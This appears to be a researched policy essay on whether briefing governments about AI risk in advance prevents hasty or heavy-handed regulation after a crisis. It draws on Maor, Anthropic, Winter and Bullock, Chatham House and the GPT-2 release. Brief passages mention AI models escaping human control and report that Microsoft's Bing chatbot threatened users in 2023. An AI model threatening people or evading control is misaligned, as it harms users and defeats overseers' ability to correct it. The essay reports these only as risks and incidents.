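# Warning governments about AI risk before a crisis, and whether it prevents overreaction later

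## What the strategy claims, and how governments were warned

In AI policy, early engagement means briefing officials about a risk, and building expertise on it inside government, before it causes serious harm. The practice took shape in the mid-2010s. Its first practitioners were AI researchers, academics at a few British and American institutes, and staff of AI companies. Think-tank analysts and congressional fellows joined later. They talked mostly about frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, and about harms these models might one day cause, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, breaking into computer systems, or escaping human control.

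People who warned governments about AI risk usually argued that a government which waits for a disaster will act too late. Some also made the less obvious argument that a government surprised by a disaster will act badly. It will legislate in a hurry about a technology that few of its staff understand, and the country may live with the resulting rules for decades. On this argument, a warning in calm years would protect people from both the risk and a bad law.

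Whittlestone and Clark (2021) make the claim most plainly, in *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development*. Jess Whittlestone was then a researcher at Cambridge, and Jack Clark worked at the AI company Anthropic, which he had co-founded. They predicted that if governments did not learn to measure AI themselves, companies would increasingly know things the state did not, some of their products would catch policymakers badly off guard, and "hurried, imprecise, and uninformed lawmaking" would follow. They proposed that governments permanently track AI research, test systems on the market and record the harm those systems do, much as they already track inflation or road traffic. Officials with that information, they argued, could step in earlier and with a lighter touch than regulation. None of their examples of AI surprising governments, such as facial recognition and deepfakes, is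 a case of hasty lawmaking, so that part of their argument is a prediction.

### Four steps from a warning to a measured response

Written out in full, the claim is a causal chain:

1. Experts warn officials about a risk that has not yet appeared.
2. Officials come to understand the risk.
3. The government builds expertise and prepares options.
4. When a crisis comes, the government's response is proportionate.

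Each of these steps can succeed without the next. A minister who has heard a warning may not have understood it, and a ministry whose staff understand AI may still have no draft law ready. A chain of fairly reliable steps can therefore be unreliable. To take an invented example, if the warnings arrive and each of the three later steps then succeeds seven times in ten, the whole chain succeeds about one time in three (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7).

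Accounts differ on how well officials understand AI risk. Tantum Collins, who had worked on AI in the White House science office, told Wiblin and Harris (2023), in *Tantum Collins on what he's learned as an AI policy insider*, that AI risk was by then on the minds of almost everyone in government who dealt with cyberattacks or biological threats. Those officials had worried about such attacks for years, so AI fitted an existing concern. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who think that advanced AI will probably kill everyone, are more pessimistic. In *Won't the situation get better once governments get more involved?*, part of the online companion to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they report that policymakers they meet in Washington often believe the companies have their AIs under control, while people in the industry tell them that regulation will fix the problem.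 Both accounts could be right, because an official can understand that a chatbot might help a terrorist and still give no thought to a model that acts against its makers.

Moving from understanding AI risk to preparing for it depends on state capacity, meaning the staff, expertise, information and legal powers a government needs to act competently. Collins said that no single body in the US government coordinated work on AI. Preparation also needs pre-positioned policy, meaning proposals drafted before a crisis so that officials can adopt them quickly when one comes. In a 2023 interview with 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, the journalist Ezra Klein said he expected AI regulation to come only after something had gone wrong. He expected legislators to then use whatever ideas were already available from people they knew and trusted. He said a white paper that seven people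 read can matter if five of them are the congressional staffers who work on the issue.

*Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2024) went further and proposed putting the preparation into law. Strict requirements would take effect automatically when AI reached certain capabilities, and would relax if progress slowed. The requirements would be written in advance, so nobody would have to draft them in the week after a disaster.

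### Overreaction and the terms around it

It is hard to settle whether a response was proportionate. Moshe Maor, a political scientist at Reichman University in Israel, noticed that his field had concepts for policy success and failure but none for a policy that goes too far or comes too soon. *Policy overreaction* (Maor 2012) starts from the psychological finding that people trust their intuitions too much. It sorts cases by whether the event was good or bad and whether officials overestimated the information they had or read it accurately. *Strategic Policy Overreaction as a Risky Policy Investment* (Maor 2019) defines an overreaction as a policy that imposes social costs, objective or perceived, without offsetting benefits. Maor accepted that this makes overreaction both a fact and a matter of interpretation.

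Perceived costs are a poor basis for comparing governments because every law has opponents who think its costs are high. A stricter and more useful standard defines an overreaction as a response whose costs exceed its benefits, judged by what officials could know when they adopted it. By this standard, a government that banned diagnostic software in every hospital because a chatbot had helped one fraudster would be overreacting, but a mayor who evacuated a city before a hurricane that then turned out to sea would not. Under-reaction, judged the same way, is a response too weak or too late for the risk. For example, British factory inspectors reported in 1898 that asbestos dust harmed workers' lungs, but Britain did not complete its ban until 1999.

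Maor's later work raises a problem for the last step of the chain. In *Deliberate disproportionate policy response* (2021), he argued that politicians sometimes overreact or under-react on purpose, largely when they are vulnerable to voters. Briefings and in-house experts can correct factual mistakes, but they do much less about a minister who understands the risk and wants to look severe before an election. If most overreaction is deliberate, early engagement addresses the wrong cause.

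Three other terms describe the moment when this happens. A focusing event is a sudden, visible harm that puts a problem on the political agenda, as the explosion at the Chernobyl reactor did for nuclear safety in 1986. A policy window is a short period in which a change that was politically impossible can pass. After the financial crisis of 2007–08, for example, governments had set up the Financial Stability Board, which monitors the global financial system, by 2009. The British foreign-policy institute Chatham House (2026) expects an AI crisis to create such a "narrow opening" for international rules, and argues that lasting regimes rarely come from foresight alone. In AI policy, a warning shot is an AI incident alarming enough to change minds but not large enough to be a catastrophe. An AI agent that broke into a hospital's computers but harmed no patient would be one.

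Political scientists use punctuated equilibrium theory to explain why change comes in such bursts. As Maor and Tosun summarise it in *The Politics of Non-Proportionate Policy Response*, the theory holds that governments swing between under-reaction and overreaction because they process information out of proportion to its importance, neglecting a problem for a long time and then attending to it all at once. Early engagement is a bet that a better-informed government would swing less.

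The case for acting before a crisis faces the Collingridge dilemma, named after David Collingridge, who set it out in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). A technology becomes harder to steer as its effects become known. In 2005 a legislature could easily have rewritten the rules for social media but had no idea how social media would affect elections. By 2020 it had a fair idea, but billions of people were using the platforms, which made the rules harder to change. People who warn governments early hope to escape the dilemma by providing some of that knowledge sooner, though sceptics doubt that much of it can be known in advance.

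### Overreacting to the warning itself

A warning can frighten a government into overreacting even without a crisis. *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, a Politico investigation of October 2023, quotes Senator Mitt Romney as saying that researchers' testimony about AI and biological weapons "underscored the fright that exists in my soul". The strategy requires governments to understand the risk, which is different from being frightened by it. *The AI Technopanic and Its Effects* argues more generally that describing AI in extremely negative terms pushes policymakers towards stringent rules, which then discourage useful work. *Rules for Robots*, from the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, raises a related worry about the proposals then before Congress. It says that newcomers from the technology industry, with little experience of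 public policy, might bring about rules that were overly hasty or badly thought out. No disaster had happened, so any haste would have come from the debate itself.

As a defence against overreaction, early engagement is worthwhile only if *p* × *S* is greater than *W*, where *p* is the probability that a crisis comes, *S* is the harm from crisis overreaction that preparation would prevent, and *W* is the harm from whatever excess the warning provokes. A country bears *W* from the day it passes a rule in response to the warning, even if the crisis never comes. Two effects could affect the size of *W*. The regulatory ratchet is the tendency of governments to keep and extend the powers they receive, so a rule prompted by a false alarm may outlive the alarm. An attention hazard is the risk that pointing out a danger draws people towards the dangerous technology.

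### Who warned whom, 2015 to 2025

The first warnings went to the people building AI. On 2 January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a think tank founded the year before, opened a four-day conference in San Juan, Puerto Rico. The Skype founder Jaan Tallinn and the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge supported it. Everyone on the organising committee came from a university, DeepMind, Microsoft or Google. According to the institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015), the programme gave an afternoon to jobs and growth, a day to human-level AI, and only the last morning to law, including the question of who should be liable when a self-driving car kills someone. The organisers kept journalists out. CSER (2017) reported that many of the same institutes met again two years later at Asilomar in California.

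Elon Musk, one of the San Juan speakers, told a meeting of US governors on 15 July 2017 that AI was "the greatest risk we face as a civilization", as quoted by Fortune (2017). According to the transcript in e-Discovery Team's *Elon Musk Governor's Interview*, he said that regulation normally comes about after bad things happen, the public protests, companies resist, and an agency is set up years later. He said society could tolerate that delay with cars and aircraft because their failures never threatened civilisation. He wanted a federal agency for AI straight away and, according to GeekWire, wanted it to begin by gaining "insight" into the threat.

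He complained that reactive regulation arrives late. He also said he was against over-regulation, but he did not predict that a government that acted late would overdo it. Much of the warning in this decade was similar, with overreaction as only one of the concerns and often a minor one.

OpenAI, then a small research laboratory, took a slower approach than giving speeches. In 2016 it hired Jack Clark, a former technology journalist, who became its policy director. In February 2019, on the day OpenAI announced its language model GPT-2, he described his work in 80,000 Hours' *Askell, Brundage & Clark on whether policy has a hope of keeping up with AI advances*. He called himself a translator and said he spent perhaps half his time explaining technical trends to policymakers and others. Usually, he said, a lobbyist who knows politics talks to an engineer who knows the technology, and neither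 ends up as well informed as they could be. He preferred to describe in person where the technology might go over the next four or five years. Legislative staff in every country he had visited told him that they needed more to read.

Others supplied governments with research, and sometimes with staff. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), opened in 2019, became one of the think tanks Washington relies on for advice about AI. The Horizon Institute for Public Service, founded in 2022, placed fellows with technical training in Senate offices and federal agencies. In Britain, Janjeva, Mulani and colleagues (2023) wrote *Strengthening Resilience to AI Risk*, a guide for officials, ahead of that autumn's international summit. They recommended that developers report more about their models, that the government collect and analyse AI incidents, and that it rule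 out autonomous agents in functions such as power supply and the nuclear deterrent. They warned that further delay could lead to widespread harm, or make the public so afraid of AI that the country missed its benefits.

By then AI risk had become a subject of ordinary politics. ChatGPT was released to the public in November 2022. In May 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told a Senate hearing that the United States should create a new agency for AI and license the most powerful models. Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley included licensing in their legislative framework, and in September the Senate majority leader, Chuck Schumer, brought executives, researchers and senators together in a closed meeting. On 1 and 2 November 2023 the British government held its AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. Twenty-eight countries, including China and the United States, and the European Union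 signed a declaration that frontier AI could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm. Britain and the United States announced the first AI safety institutes, government bodies that test advanced models. The Hoover Institution and Stanford's institute for AI later held a conference where "newly minted AI regulators" discussed with academics and executives how governments learn to evaluate such models.

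The first American statutes aimed at frontier developers followed in 2025, enacted by California in September and New York in December. Both require large developers to publish how they manage severe risks and to report serious safety incidents to the state. Neither requires a licence. They are closer to the information for governments that Whittlestone and Clark had asked for than to what Altman had proposed. Stuart Russell, who sat on the organising committee in Puerto Rico, has continued to argue for acting early. According to Computer Weekly, he told a technology conference in Singapore that waiting for a major AI disaster before acting would be a serious mistake.

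### The community and its money

The people warning governments never formed a single camp. In *Bridging the Gap*, Stix and Maas (2021) described a fuzzy split between people who worked on present harms, such as biased algorithms and surveillance, and people who worked on the long-term effects of much more capable systems. They feared that politicians would come to see the field as quarrelling interest groups rather than a united source of expert advice, and that the chance to shape policy would pass as people settled on how to frame the issues. While writing the paper, Charlotte Stix coordinated the European Commission's expert group on AI.

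The people who stressed catastrophic risk formed a small circle and changed jobs within it. Jason Matheny was the founding director of CSET, moved to the Biden White House, and then ran the RAND Corporation, a large research institute that advises the US government. While running RAND, he also became a trustee of Anthropic in September 2023. Many in this circle belonged to or sympathised with effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how money and careers can do the most good and that gives great weight to the risk of human extinction.

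Much of the American money came from Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, whose main funders are Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. In 2023, Politico traced the group's grants. CSET had received $55 million before its launch and $42 million more in 2021. RAND had received $5.5 million for work on advanced AI and $10 million for biosecurity, both in the spring of 2023. Horizon's first group of fellows cost nearly $3 million, and more than a dozen fellows were then working in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. Schumer's three closest allies on AI legislation each had a Horizon fellow in their office, working on AI or biosecurity. Open Philanthropy had also given OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic.

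Critics objected to this on several grounds. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, thought that the focus on existential danger would draw lawmakers away from bias, misinformation and privacy, and that licensing would entrench the leading companies. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University who had helped write the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, called the catastrophic scenarios "speculative science fiction" and worried that Congress would give AI its attention only once. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight saw a conflict of interest in fellows drafting laws on subjects in which their funder had a stake. Lazzaro (2023), in *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington*, read the affair as a sign of how open government is to special interests of every kind, and compared it with the larger sum of nearly $69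 million that five big technology companies had spent on federal lobbying in 2022.

The funders and Horizon rejected most of this. Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, said the fellowship pursued no particular policy and did not screen applicants for their beliefs about long-term risk, although Open Philanthropy had said in an August 2022 document that the programme would consider people who shared its interest in global catastrophic risks. Mike Levine, a spokesman for Open Philanthropy, argued that rules for frontier models would burden the richest companies most. People in the network also disagreed about licensing. Jeff Alstott, a RAND researcher, sent a detailed licensing plan to about forty congressional staffers in the spring of 2023, while Clark wrote publicly that June that licensing looked like "picking winners".

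Attacks from the right came later and had a different target. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* covered Horizon's placements and seed money again. The Bull Moose Project's *The $43 Billion Machine*, a partisan document, claims that 99.8 per cent of the political giving by Moskovitz and a few other donors went to Democrats.

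This is relevant to whether officials would act on the warnings, since Klein's account of crises depends on trust in the source, but it doesn't show whether the warnings were true. A Republican senator who has come to see the experts as a Democratic donor's staff may ignore their proposals when a crisis creates an opportunity to adopt them. Zwetsloot and the critics did agree that outsiders had so much room to influence policy because Congress and the agencies had so few technical staff of their own.

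### What would test the claim

Testing the strategy requires comparing how often warned and unwarned governments respond proportionately to similar shocks. Finding a warned government that behaved sensibly after a crisis is not enough, because some governments behave sensibly without any warning. The comparison would need shocks of comparable size, a record of how far along the chain each government had got beforehand, and judges of proportionality who did not know which governments had been warned. The judges would also have to count under-reaction, or a government that did nothing would get a perfect score.

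Even then, the comparison could mislead, because governments that listen to experts probably already had competent staff, and their good conduct in a crisis might be due to the staff rather than the warning. Preparation may also prevent some crises. Researchers could then study only the crises it failed to prevent, which would make early engagement look less effective than it is.

The strategy is also hard to test on AI because, after the Bletchley summit, no government with a sizeable AI industry could claim that it hadn't been warned. These governments still differ in how much they understood and prepared, but older technologies and other kinds of disaster offer cleaner comparisons.

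## The case for warning governments early

In October 2024, Anthropic's *The case for targeted regulation* urged governments to act on AI within eighteen months. Anthropic argued that narrow rules adopted in that time could reduce the risk of a catastrophe without holding back useful work. If governments delayed, they might end up with "poorly-designed, knee-jerk regulation" that would slow progress and fail to prevent harm. Whittlestone and Clark had predicted hurried lawmaking three years earlier, and Anthropic added a date. As an AI developer, Anthropic would itself have to obey any resulting law.

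Anthropic justified the deadline by pointing to how fast AI was improving. On a test of real programming problems, the best result it cited rose from 1.96 per cent in October 2023 to 49 per cent a year later. On the hardest questions in a test of graduate-level science, scores roughly doubled in ten months to 77.3 per cent, close to the 81.2 per cent that human experts scored. The company conceded that AI still gave someone trying to make a weapon only a little more help than existing software and the internet did. These numbers are good evidence that dangerous abilities were getting closer, but they are irrelevant to whether governments that act late write bad laws, and Anthropic gave no example of a government that had done so.

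Anthropic wanted a law resembling its own Responsible Scaling Policy, under which stricter safeguards apply once a model reaches a defined level of capability. Companies would have to publish such policies along with their test results, and someone would check that these were accurate. The law would also be short and simple, and encourage companies to adopt policies that worked. Anthropic feared that burdensome or illogical rules could turn people against efforts to prevent catastrophes. A company can easily comply with a rule modelled on its own practice, so the proposal is weak evidence that Anthropic was arguing against its own interests.

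### Why Anthropic moved from transparency to binding tests

The eighteen months ran out in April 2026. California and New York had passed their transparency laws by then, but Congress had passed nothing comparable. In June, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained in *Policy on the AI Exponential* why the company had not pushed for more. He wrote that it was clear in 2023 and 2024 that AI might one day help someone make a biological weapon, or act dangerously on its own, but that nobody knew what form the danger would take or how to test for it. He therefore saw a high risk that an early law would create pointless paperwork and miss the real problem.

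Amodei said that when Anthropic fixed a list of safety requirements for future models in its own policy, it repeatedly found that requirements that mattered very little could take up 95 per cent of the compliance work, while some of the biggest risks were missing from the list. (The figure reads as an illustration, not a measurement.) Because a statute is harder to rewrite than a company policy, Anthropic supported laws that made developers disclose their safety procedures and report serious incidents, which would give later legislators evidence to work from. Amodei grouped these laws with export controls on chips and the collection of data on jobs, as policies that "preserve optionality, tee up a fast reaction in the future".

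Amodei now thinks the time to react has come. He was persuaded by Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that had found thousands of unknown security flaws in software. He wants the United States to regulate the most powerful models roughly as the Federal Aviation Administration regulates aircraft. Qualified outsiders would test every model above a certain computing threshold for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of human control, and automated research that speeds up the other three. The government could block a model that failed, or withdraw one already on the market, with safeguards against political favouritism. Amodei also expects that some later models may need stricter rules, closer to those for nuclear material, but he does not want to write them yet.

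In 2024, Anthropic expected waiting to lead to bad law, whereas its chief executive, Amodei, said in 2026 that writing binding rules too soon would have done so. These positions are compatible if early law is limited to disclosure and binding rules wait for evidence. However, Amodei's account simplifies the record. In its 2024 proposal, Anthropic said that transparency alone would not guarantee good safety policies and asked for legal incentives too. Amodei also admits that the modest measures "felt like all that was possible", so Anthropic's restraint was partly political. Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, also had doubts about strong early regulation.

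Amodei is also asking for binding law just after an alarming event, when governments are likely to legislate badly, according to the 2024 argument. Anthropic released a legislative proposal with the essay. If that proposal is well thought out and Congress uses it, early engagement would be working as its supporters hope.

### Radical optionality

In *Radical Optionality* (April 2026), Christoph Winter and Charlie Bullock, who study law and AI, develop the idea of preserving options into a full strategy. They want governments to avoid heavy regulation for now and spend the time learning how to regulate well. They start from four assumptions. AI might transform society as much as the industrial revolution did, possibly within ten years. Nobody knows what such AI will be able to do or how best to govern it. Because it will have military uses, governments will inevitably oversee it to some degree.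 And governments need years to build institutions that can oversee it competently.

The third assumption is aimed at people who want no regulation at all. If the state will eventually intervene, the choice is between competent and incompetent intervention, so even a company that dislikes regulation has good reason to prefer competent regulators. Winter and Bullock expect an unprepared government to be "hamfisted and overly harsh" once it realises what is happening. They argue that a better-informed government will not need to be so heavy-handed in an emergency.

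Winter and Bullock direct the second assumption at people who want strict rules immediately. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Within months, the Chinese company DeepSeek had built a leading model from a base model whose final training run apparently cost less than $6 million. Winter and Bullock point out that a regulator could have changed the threshold quickly, but changing the statute would have taken a new bill. They would therefore let an agency decide which models count as frontier models. They also favour conditional rules, like those Bengio and colleagues proposed.

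Most of their other proposals would place little burden on the industry. They want developers to report test results to the government. They also want legal protection for employees who disclose dangers, a properly funded federal testing body, and a reserve of private experts whom officials could call on in an emergency. They estimate that a federal reporting rule proposed under President Biden would have required about five companies to each send one email every few months. The government abandoned the rule after President Trump revoked the executive order behind it.

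In terms of the inequality *p* × *S* > *W*, radical optionality is meant to keep *W*, the harm from acting on the warning, very small. Suppose that *W* is a fiftieth of what good preparation would save in a crisis. The measures are then worth having if the chance of a crisis is above 2 per cent. If preparation works only one time in three, the chance needs to be above 6 per cent, which is still low. The argument therefore depends much more on whether *W* is small than on forecasts of a crisis.

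Winter and Bullock go further, arguing that governments should spend almost without limit on such measures because even a 5 per cent chance of helping would justify the money. This is less convincing, since elsewhere in the essay they object to people who justify strict regulation with a small chance of an unlimited loss, and their own case for spending has a similar form. They exempt any measure that would slow innovation, so the dispute is only about taxpayers' money.

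Winter and Bullock also consider the objection that a government given new powers will look for reasons to use them. They accept that the powers might be abused but think it short-sighted to prevent overregulation by keeping regulators weak. They would rely on elected politicians to supervise the agencies, and they note that most of their proposals only supply information or staff. That answer works for a law protecting whistleblowers, but less well for an agency's freedom to redefine which companies a law covers, which is a power to regulate. They did leave out wider emergency powers, an obvious option, and they cite a dispute in which the US Department of War appeared to them to be using powers meant for foreign adversaries and wartime to punish Anthropic over a contract.

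### Rules that gather evidence

*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) argues that a lack of evidence about AI risk can justify postponing substantive rules but makes process rules more urgent, because process rules would produce the missing information. Substantive rules limit what developers can do with their systems, as a ban on an ingredient does in the food industry. Process rules limit how developers go about it, as a requirement to print nutrition facts does. The paper makes this distinction in reply to opponents of early regulation, who often say that governments should wait for better evidence.

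Proponents of early warning argue that waiting for evidence to accumulate would not work, because the companies hold much of it and choose what to release. When Microsoft's Bing chatbot began threatening users in 2023, Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on its cause. Lawyers advise companies against writing down the dangers of their products, since the documents may be used against them in court. Some harms are also hard to measure in a laboratory, and there is no record of a new kind of accident until it happens. The space shuttle Challenger, for example, launched successfully nine times before it broke up.

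Casper and colleagues list fifteen goals for evidence-seeking law, including registration of the largest models, outside risk assessments, incident reports and documented procedures for shutting a model down. By their count in February 2025, the European Union had fully met nine. Britain and the United States had each met one, by setting up a government AI institute.

They describe the burden as light, partly because the main developers have already promised to do several of these things. But they also want courts to be able to compare a defendant's safety documents with those of its competitors, and they expect this to change how companies behave. A rule with that effect is a real burden, even if it is worthwhile. Their defence of cost and compute thresholds considers no outcome worse than a few harmless companies having to fill in extra forms. It overlooks the opposite error, illustrated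 by DeepSeek, of setting a threshold so high that it misses a very capable model.

They answer the worry that information rules will lead to harsher rules later by saying that this would happen only if the information persuaded legislators. They add that it would be strange to protect a democracy from facts about its own technology. This reply is strong if legislators respond to what the evidence shows, but weaker when a senator reads out a frightening, unrepresentative incident report on television.

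These writers agree on disclosure but differ on when binding limits should follow. Amodei wants them now, Winter and Bullock wanted to wait until they were clearly needed, and Casper and colleagues leave the question open. All of them rely on some mix of three effects, for which the evidence differs: a warned government might be less surprised by a crisis, have more capable staff, or have a draft law ready.

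### Less surprise

Anthropic's own forecasting record is a rough test of the first effect. In 2023 the company warned that frontier models might pose real cyber risks within two to three years, and Mythos Preview, a model that posed such risks, appeared within that time. The accurate warning was not enough to prepare officials. Amodei reports that most policymakers had been hard to persuade of anything but a hands-off approach, and that the model "scrambled the global cybersecurity landscape" when it arrived. Winter and Bullock added that releasing a model like this to everyone without telling anybody would probably have been legal.

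Early warnings to governments may fail partly because people find it difficult to believe in exponential growth, even when it is their job to follow it. For more than a decade, the International Energy Agency kept predicting that the growth of solar power would level off, while the industry grew by about 25 per cent a year. An official who hears that AI will be dangerous in three years, but sees a chatbot making silly mistakes today, will probably doubt the warning.

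Governments can also know about a danger in general without knowing what to do when it arrives. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, the Chatham House paper on AI crises (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026), describes the WannaCry attack of May 2017 as unprecedented but not unexpected. WannaCry was malicious software that encrypted people's files for ransom, and it spread through a flaw that specialists already knew about. Within a day it had infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries. In Britain it struck over a third of the trusts that run the state health service. Some trusts switched off their systems as a precaution because no central advice had reached them in time. The attack cost the health service £92 million.

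The trusts that shut down acted reasonably given what they knew, so they did not overreact. But they chose a broad measure because they lacked information, which supports the claim that better-informed authorities can respond more narrowly. They needed advice about this particular attack while it was happening. A briefing on ransomware two years earlier would not have provided that, though it might have persuaded someone to fix the flaw.

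### More state capacity

A government with its own experts can get advice when it needs it. Wilkinson and colleagues draw their main evidence from the financial crisis of 2007–08, when more than $2 trillion in asset values disappeared and banks failed in many countries at once. Governments responded quickly because central banks, finance ministries and the G20 already existed, had legal powers, and understood how trouble spreads from one bank to another. Even the new Financial Stability Board replaced an older forum. Similarly, after Chernobyl, governments could negotiate safety conventions through the International Atomic Energy Agency. In both cases, the crisis gave existing bodies more work and authority.

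This shows that capacity makes a response faster, but it is much less clear whether capacity makes a response proportionate. Wilkinson and colleagues acknowledge that people still dispute the success of the financial rescue, that critics thought it gave regulators and technocrats too much power, and that poorer countries had little say in rules that affected them. The same central banks and ministries had failed to stop the crisis from building. The paper draws on interviews, desk research and three crises chosen for their variety. It does not compare well-staffed governments with badly staffed ones facing the same shock.

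Still, this effect has the most plausible mechanism of the three. A regulator that can test a model itself doesn't have to choose between believing the company and banning the product. But Winter and Bullock report that the US government and the EU both struggle to hire AI specialists, who may earn many times a government salary at private companies. Britain gives its AI Security Institute roughly ten times the funding of its American counterpart, and Winter and Bullock consider even that far too little.

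### Drafts ready for use

A government with few experts can still act fast if somebody has written the law beforehand. The blogger gabsherm argues in *The Pre-Positioning Problem*, much as Klein does, that in an emergency Congress works almost entirely from proposals that already exist. In 2008, for example, Congress took only days to pass the Troubled Asset Relief Program, which let the Treasury spend public money on rescuing banks. According to gabsherm, the program's terms grew out of a three-page proposal that the Treasury had drafted months before.

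A better example of early engagement is the Cyberspace Solarium Commission (2020), which Congress set up to work out how to defend the country against major cyberattacks. An independent senator and a Republican congressman co-chaired it. Its staff held more than 300 interviews and asked outside teams to challenge its ideas. The commission published its report on 11 March 2020, with an appendix of draft bills "that Congress can rapidly act upon", and later sent 54 legislative proposals to the relevant committees.

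In December 2020, nine months after the report, the public learned of the SolarWinds breach, in which hackers had broken into government agencies through updates to widely used software. In 2022 Congress passed the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act, which requires companies running critical infrastructure to report serious attacks to the federal government. According to gabsherm, the act drew heavily on the commission's recommendations.

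The dates support this account, because the idea of a reporting law was circulating before the crisis. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, confirms that the commission had proposed a law on incident reporting for critical infrastructure. In August 2020, before the breach became public, the trade magazine FCW (2020) included "Pass a national cyber incident reporting law" in a list of cybersecurity proposals. This does not prove that the drafters of the act copied the commission's text, or that Congress would have done worse without it. The act also came more than a year after the breach became public, and that time to deliberate could by itself explain a fairly measured law.

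gabsherm also writes that the government implemented roughly 80 per cent of the commission's recommendations over the following five years. The official count is lower. Ma (2025), in *2025 Annual Report on Implementation*, written for the commission's successor body, CSC 2.0, assessed the original 82 recommendations as follows:

| Status | 2024 report | 2025 report |
|---|---|---|
| Fully implemented | 48% | 35% |
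| Nearing implementation | 32% | 34% |
| Both together | 80% | 69% |

The 80 per cent figure probably comes from adding the first two rows for 2024, and so includes recommendations that the government had not finished carrying out. The decline in the following year matters more for the strategy. CyberScoop, a news site, reported that the country had regressed for the first time in five annual assessments, and that CSC 2.0 wanted the Trump administration to reverse cuts to cybersecurity staff and budgets. Early engagement may therefore succeed completely and still leave a government unprepared if the crisis comes after the next round of cuts.

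### Why a ready draft may not be a moderate one

The commission opened its report with a short story in which a Senate aide drafts an emergency law after a catastrophic cyberattack on Washington. The aide takes most of the preamble from legislation written after the attacks of 11 September 2001, because nothing else seems close enough, and concludes that it is too late for any law to help.

Congress passed the USA PATRIOT Act within weeks of the September 11 attacks. According to gabsherm, surveillance proposals that had been waiting for enough political support became the backbone of the act. The government later relied on this sweeping law to collect the phone records of millions of Americans whom nobody suspected of anything. It is harder to say whether the act's harms outweighed its benefits, judged by what officials knew that October, and we can't infer from one case how legislatures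 usually behave after disasters. But the people who wanted more surveillance had done what advocates of preparing policy in advance would recommend, by having proposals ready before the attacks made it possible to pass them.

A draft law may go unpassed because nobody has had time for it or because legislators think it goes too far, and a crisis removes both obstacles. Preparing a draft early saves writing time, but much of the danger in an emergency is that opponents have too little time to examine the law. A draft is likely to be moderate if opponents examined it beforehand. Proposals that have merely waited for the public to become frightened enough have not been examined this way. The Solarium commissioners got some of that scrutiny by bringing in both parties and outside critics, and they also said they did not want to burden companies with onerous rules.

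Chatham House recommends that states prepare "off-the-shelf" agreements on AI that they could adopt in a crisis. It says states should settle in advance what an agreement covers, what it obliges them to do and, in general terms, how to enforce it. Each agreement should have separable parts, so that governments can adopt only those that suit the crisis, and should rely on existing enforcement bodies. Chatham House gives the example of the 2016 Kigali Amendment, which phases down hydrofluorocarbons, a group of chemicals used in refrigeration. An American-led draft was ready years before enough countries were willing to sign.

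The Kigali Amendment is encouraging but not a close parallel. It amended the Montreal Protocol, a treaty that governments had operated for decades, and it passed because political positions shifted, without pressure from a disaster. Chatham House also wants governments to write emergency powers for AI that would take effect under defined conditions and let officials demand data or temporarily restrict a system. Courts would set limits on these powers, and officials would have to be open about using them. If legislators agree on those limits before a crisis, nobody has to argue for them right after an attack, when asking for limits can look like weakness.

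People outside government have less control over which draft gets used. gabsherm notes that the bank rescue, the cyber reporting act and the PATRIOT Act all came out of relationships inside government, and counts more than 3,500 registered federal lobbyists working on AI. After an AI disaster, a congressional aide would have many prepared proposals to choose from, including some written by company lobbyists.

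## The case that early warnings backfire

Jack Clark helped make the case for early engagement in 2021 and has since written some of the best criticism of it. Critics argue that experts who warn too soon lose credibility, that governments keep any powers they take in response to a warning, that early proposals provoke organised opposition, and that AI companies use warnings to burden their rivals. Clark has made the first three arguments himself, and he traces many of his doubts to OpenAI's announcement of its language model GPT-2 in February 2019.

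### GPT-2 and the cost of warning too soon

OpenAI trained GPT-2 to predict the next word in text from eight million web pages. The model could continue a passage in almost any style for about a page, but not reliably. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) reported that it produced a reasonable sample about half the time on familiar subjects such as Brexit, did worse on technical ones, and sometimes described fires burning under water. OpenAI still feared that people would use it to write misleading news, impersonate others online, and produce abuse, spam and phishing messages in bulk.

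OpenAI therefore published a technical paper and a version about 8 per cent of the full size, but withheld the full model, the training data and the training code. It admitted that it was not sure this was the right decision, and that other researchers could reproduce the work. It hoped to limit who had such a model at first, and to give the field time to discuss what researchers should publish. It also asked governments to track AI's progress and spread. Clark and Dario Amodei, then his colleague at OpenAI, both signed the announcement.

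According to Axios' *Keeping AI away from the bad guys*, OpenAI was the first major research group known to have kept AI work secret for safety reasons. Many researchers accused it of a publicity stunt. One newspaper headline was "Brace for the robot apocalypse." The digital-rights group EFF objected that OpenAI had let a few journalists try the full model while refusing access to academics, and had published a list of possible dangers without a proper risk assessment. EFF also rejected OpenAI's comparison with security researchers, who keep a software flaw secret until the maker has fixed it. It argued that no company could issue a fix for convincing fake text, so the public had to learn to cope with it, and secrecy would delay that. Anima Anandkumar, who directed machine-learning research at Nvidia, told VentureBeat's *Experts say OpenAI's controversial model is a potential threat to society*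 that withholding the model would hurt students and poorly funded researchers while doing little to stop malicious people from copying it.

People who worked on AI policy mostly approved. CSET's *GPT-2 Kickstarted the Conversation About Publication Norms in the AI Research Community* describes them as grateful that somebody had started setting norms for risky research, even if this model was not especially dangerous. The split between policy people and technical specialists is a problem for anyone who warns governments, because a careful official will ask a specialist for a second opinion, and in 2019 that specialist might well have said that OpenAI was exaggerating.

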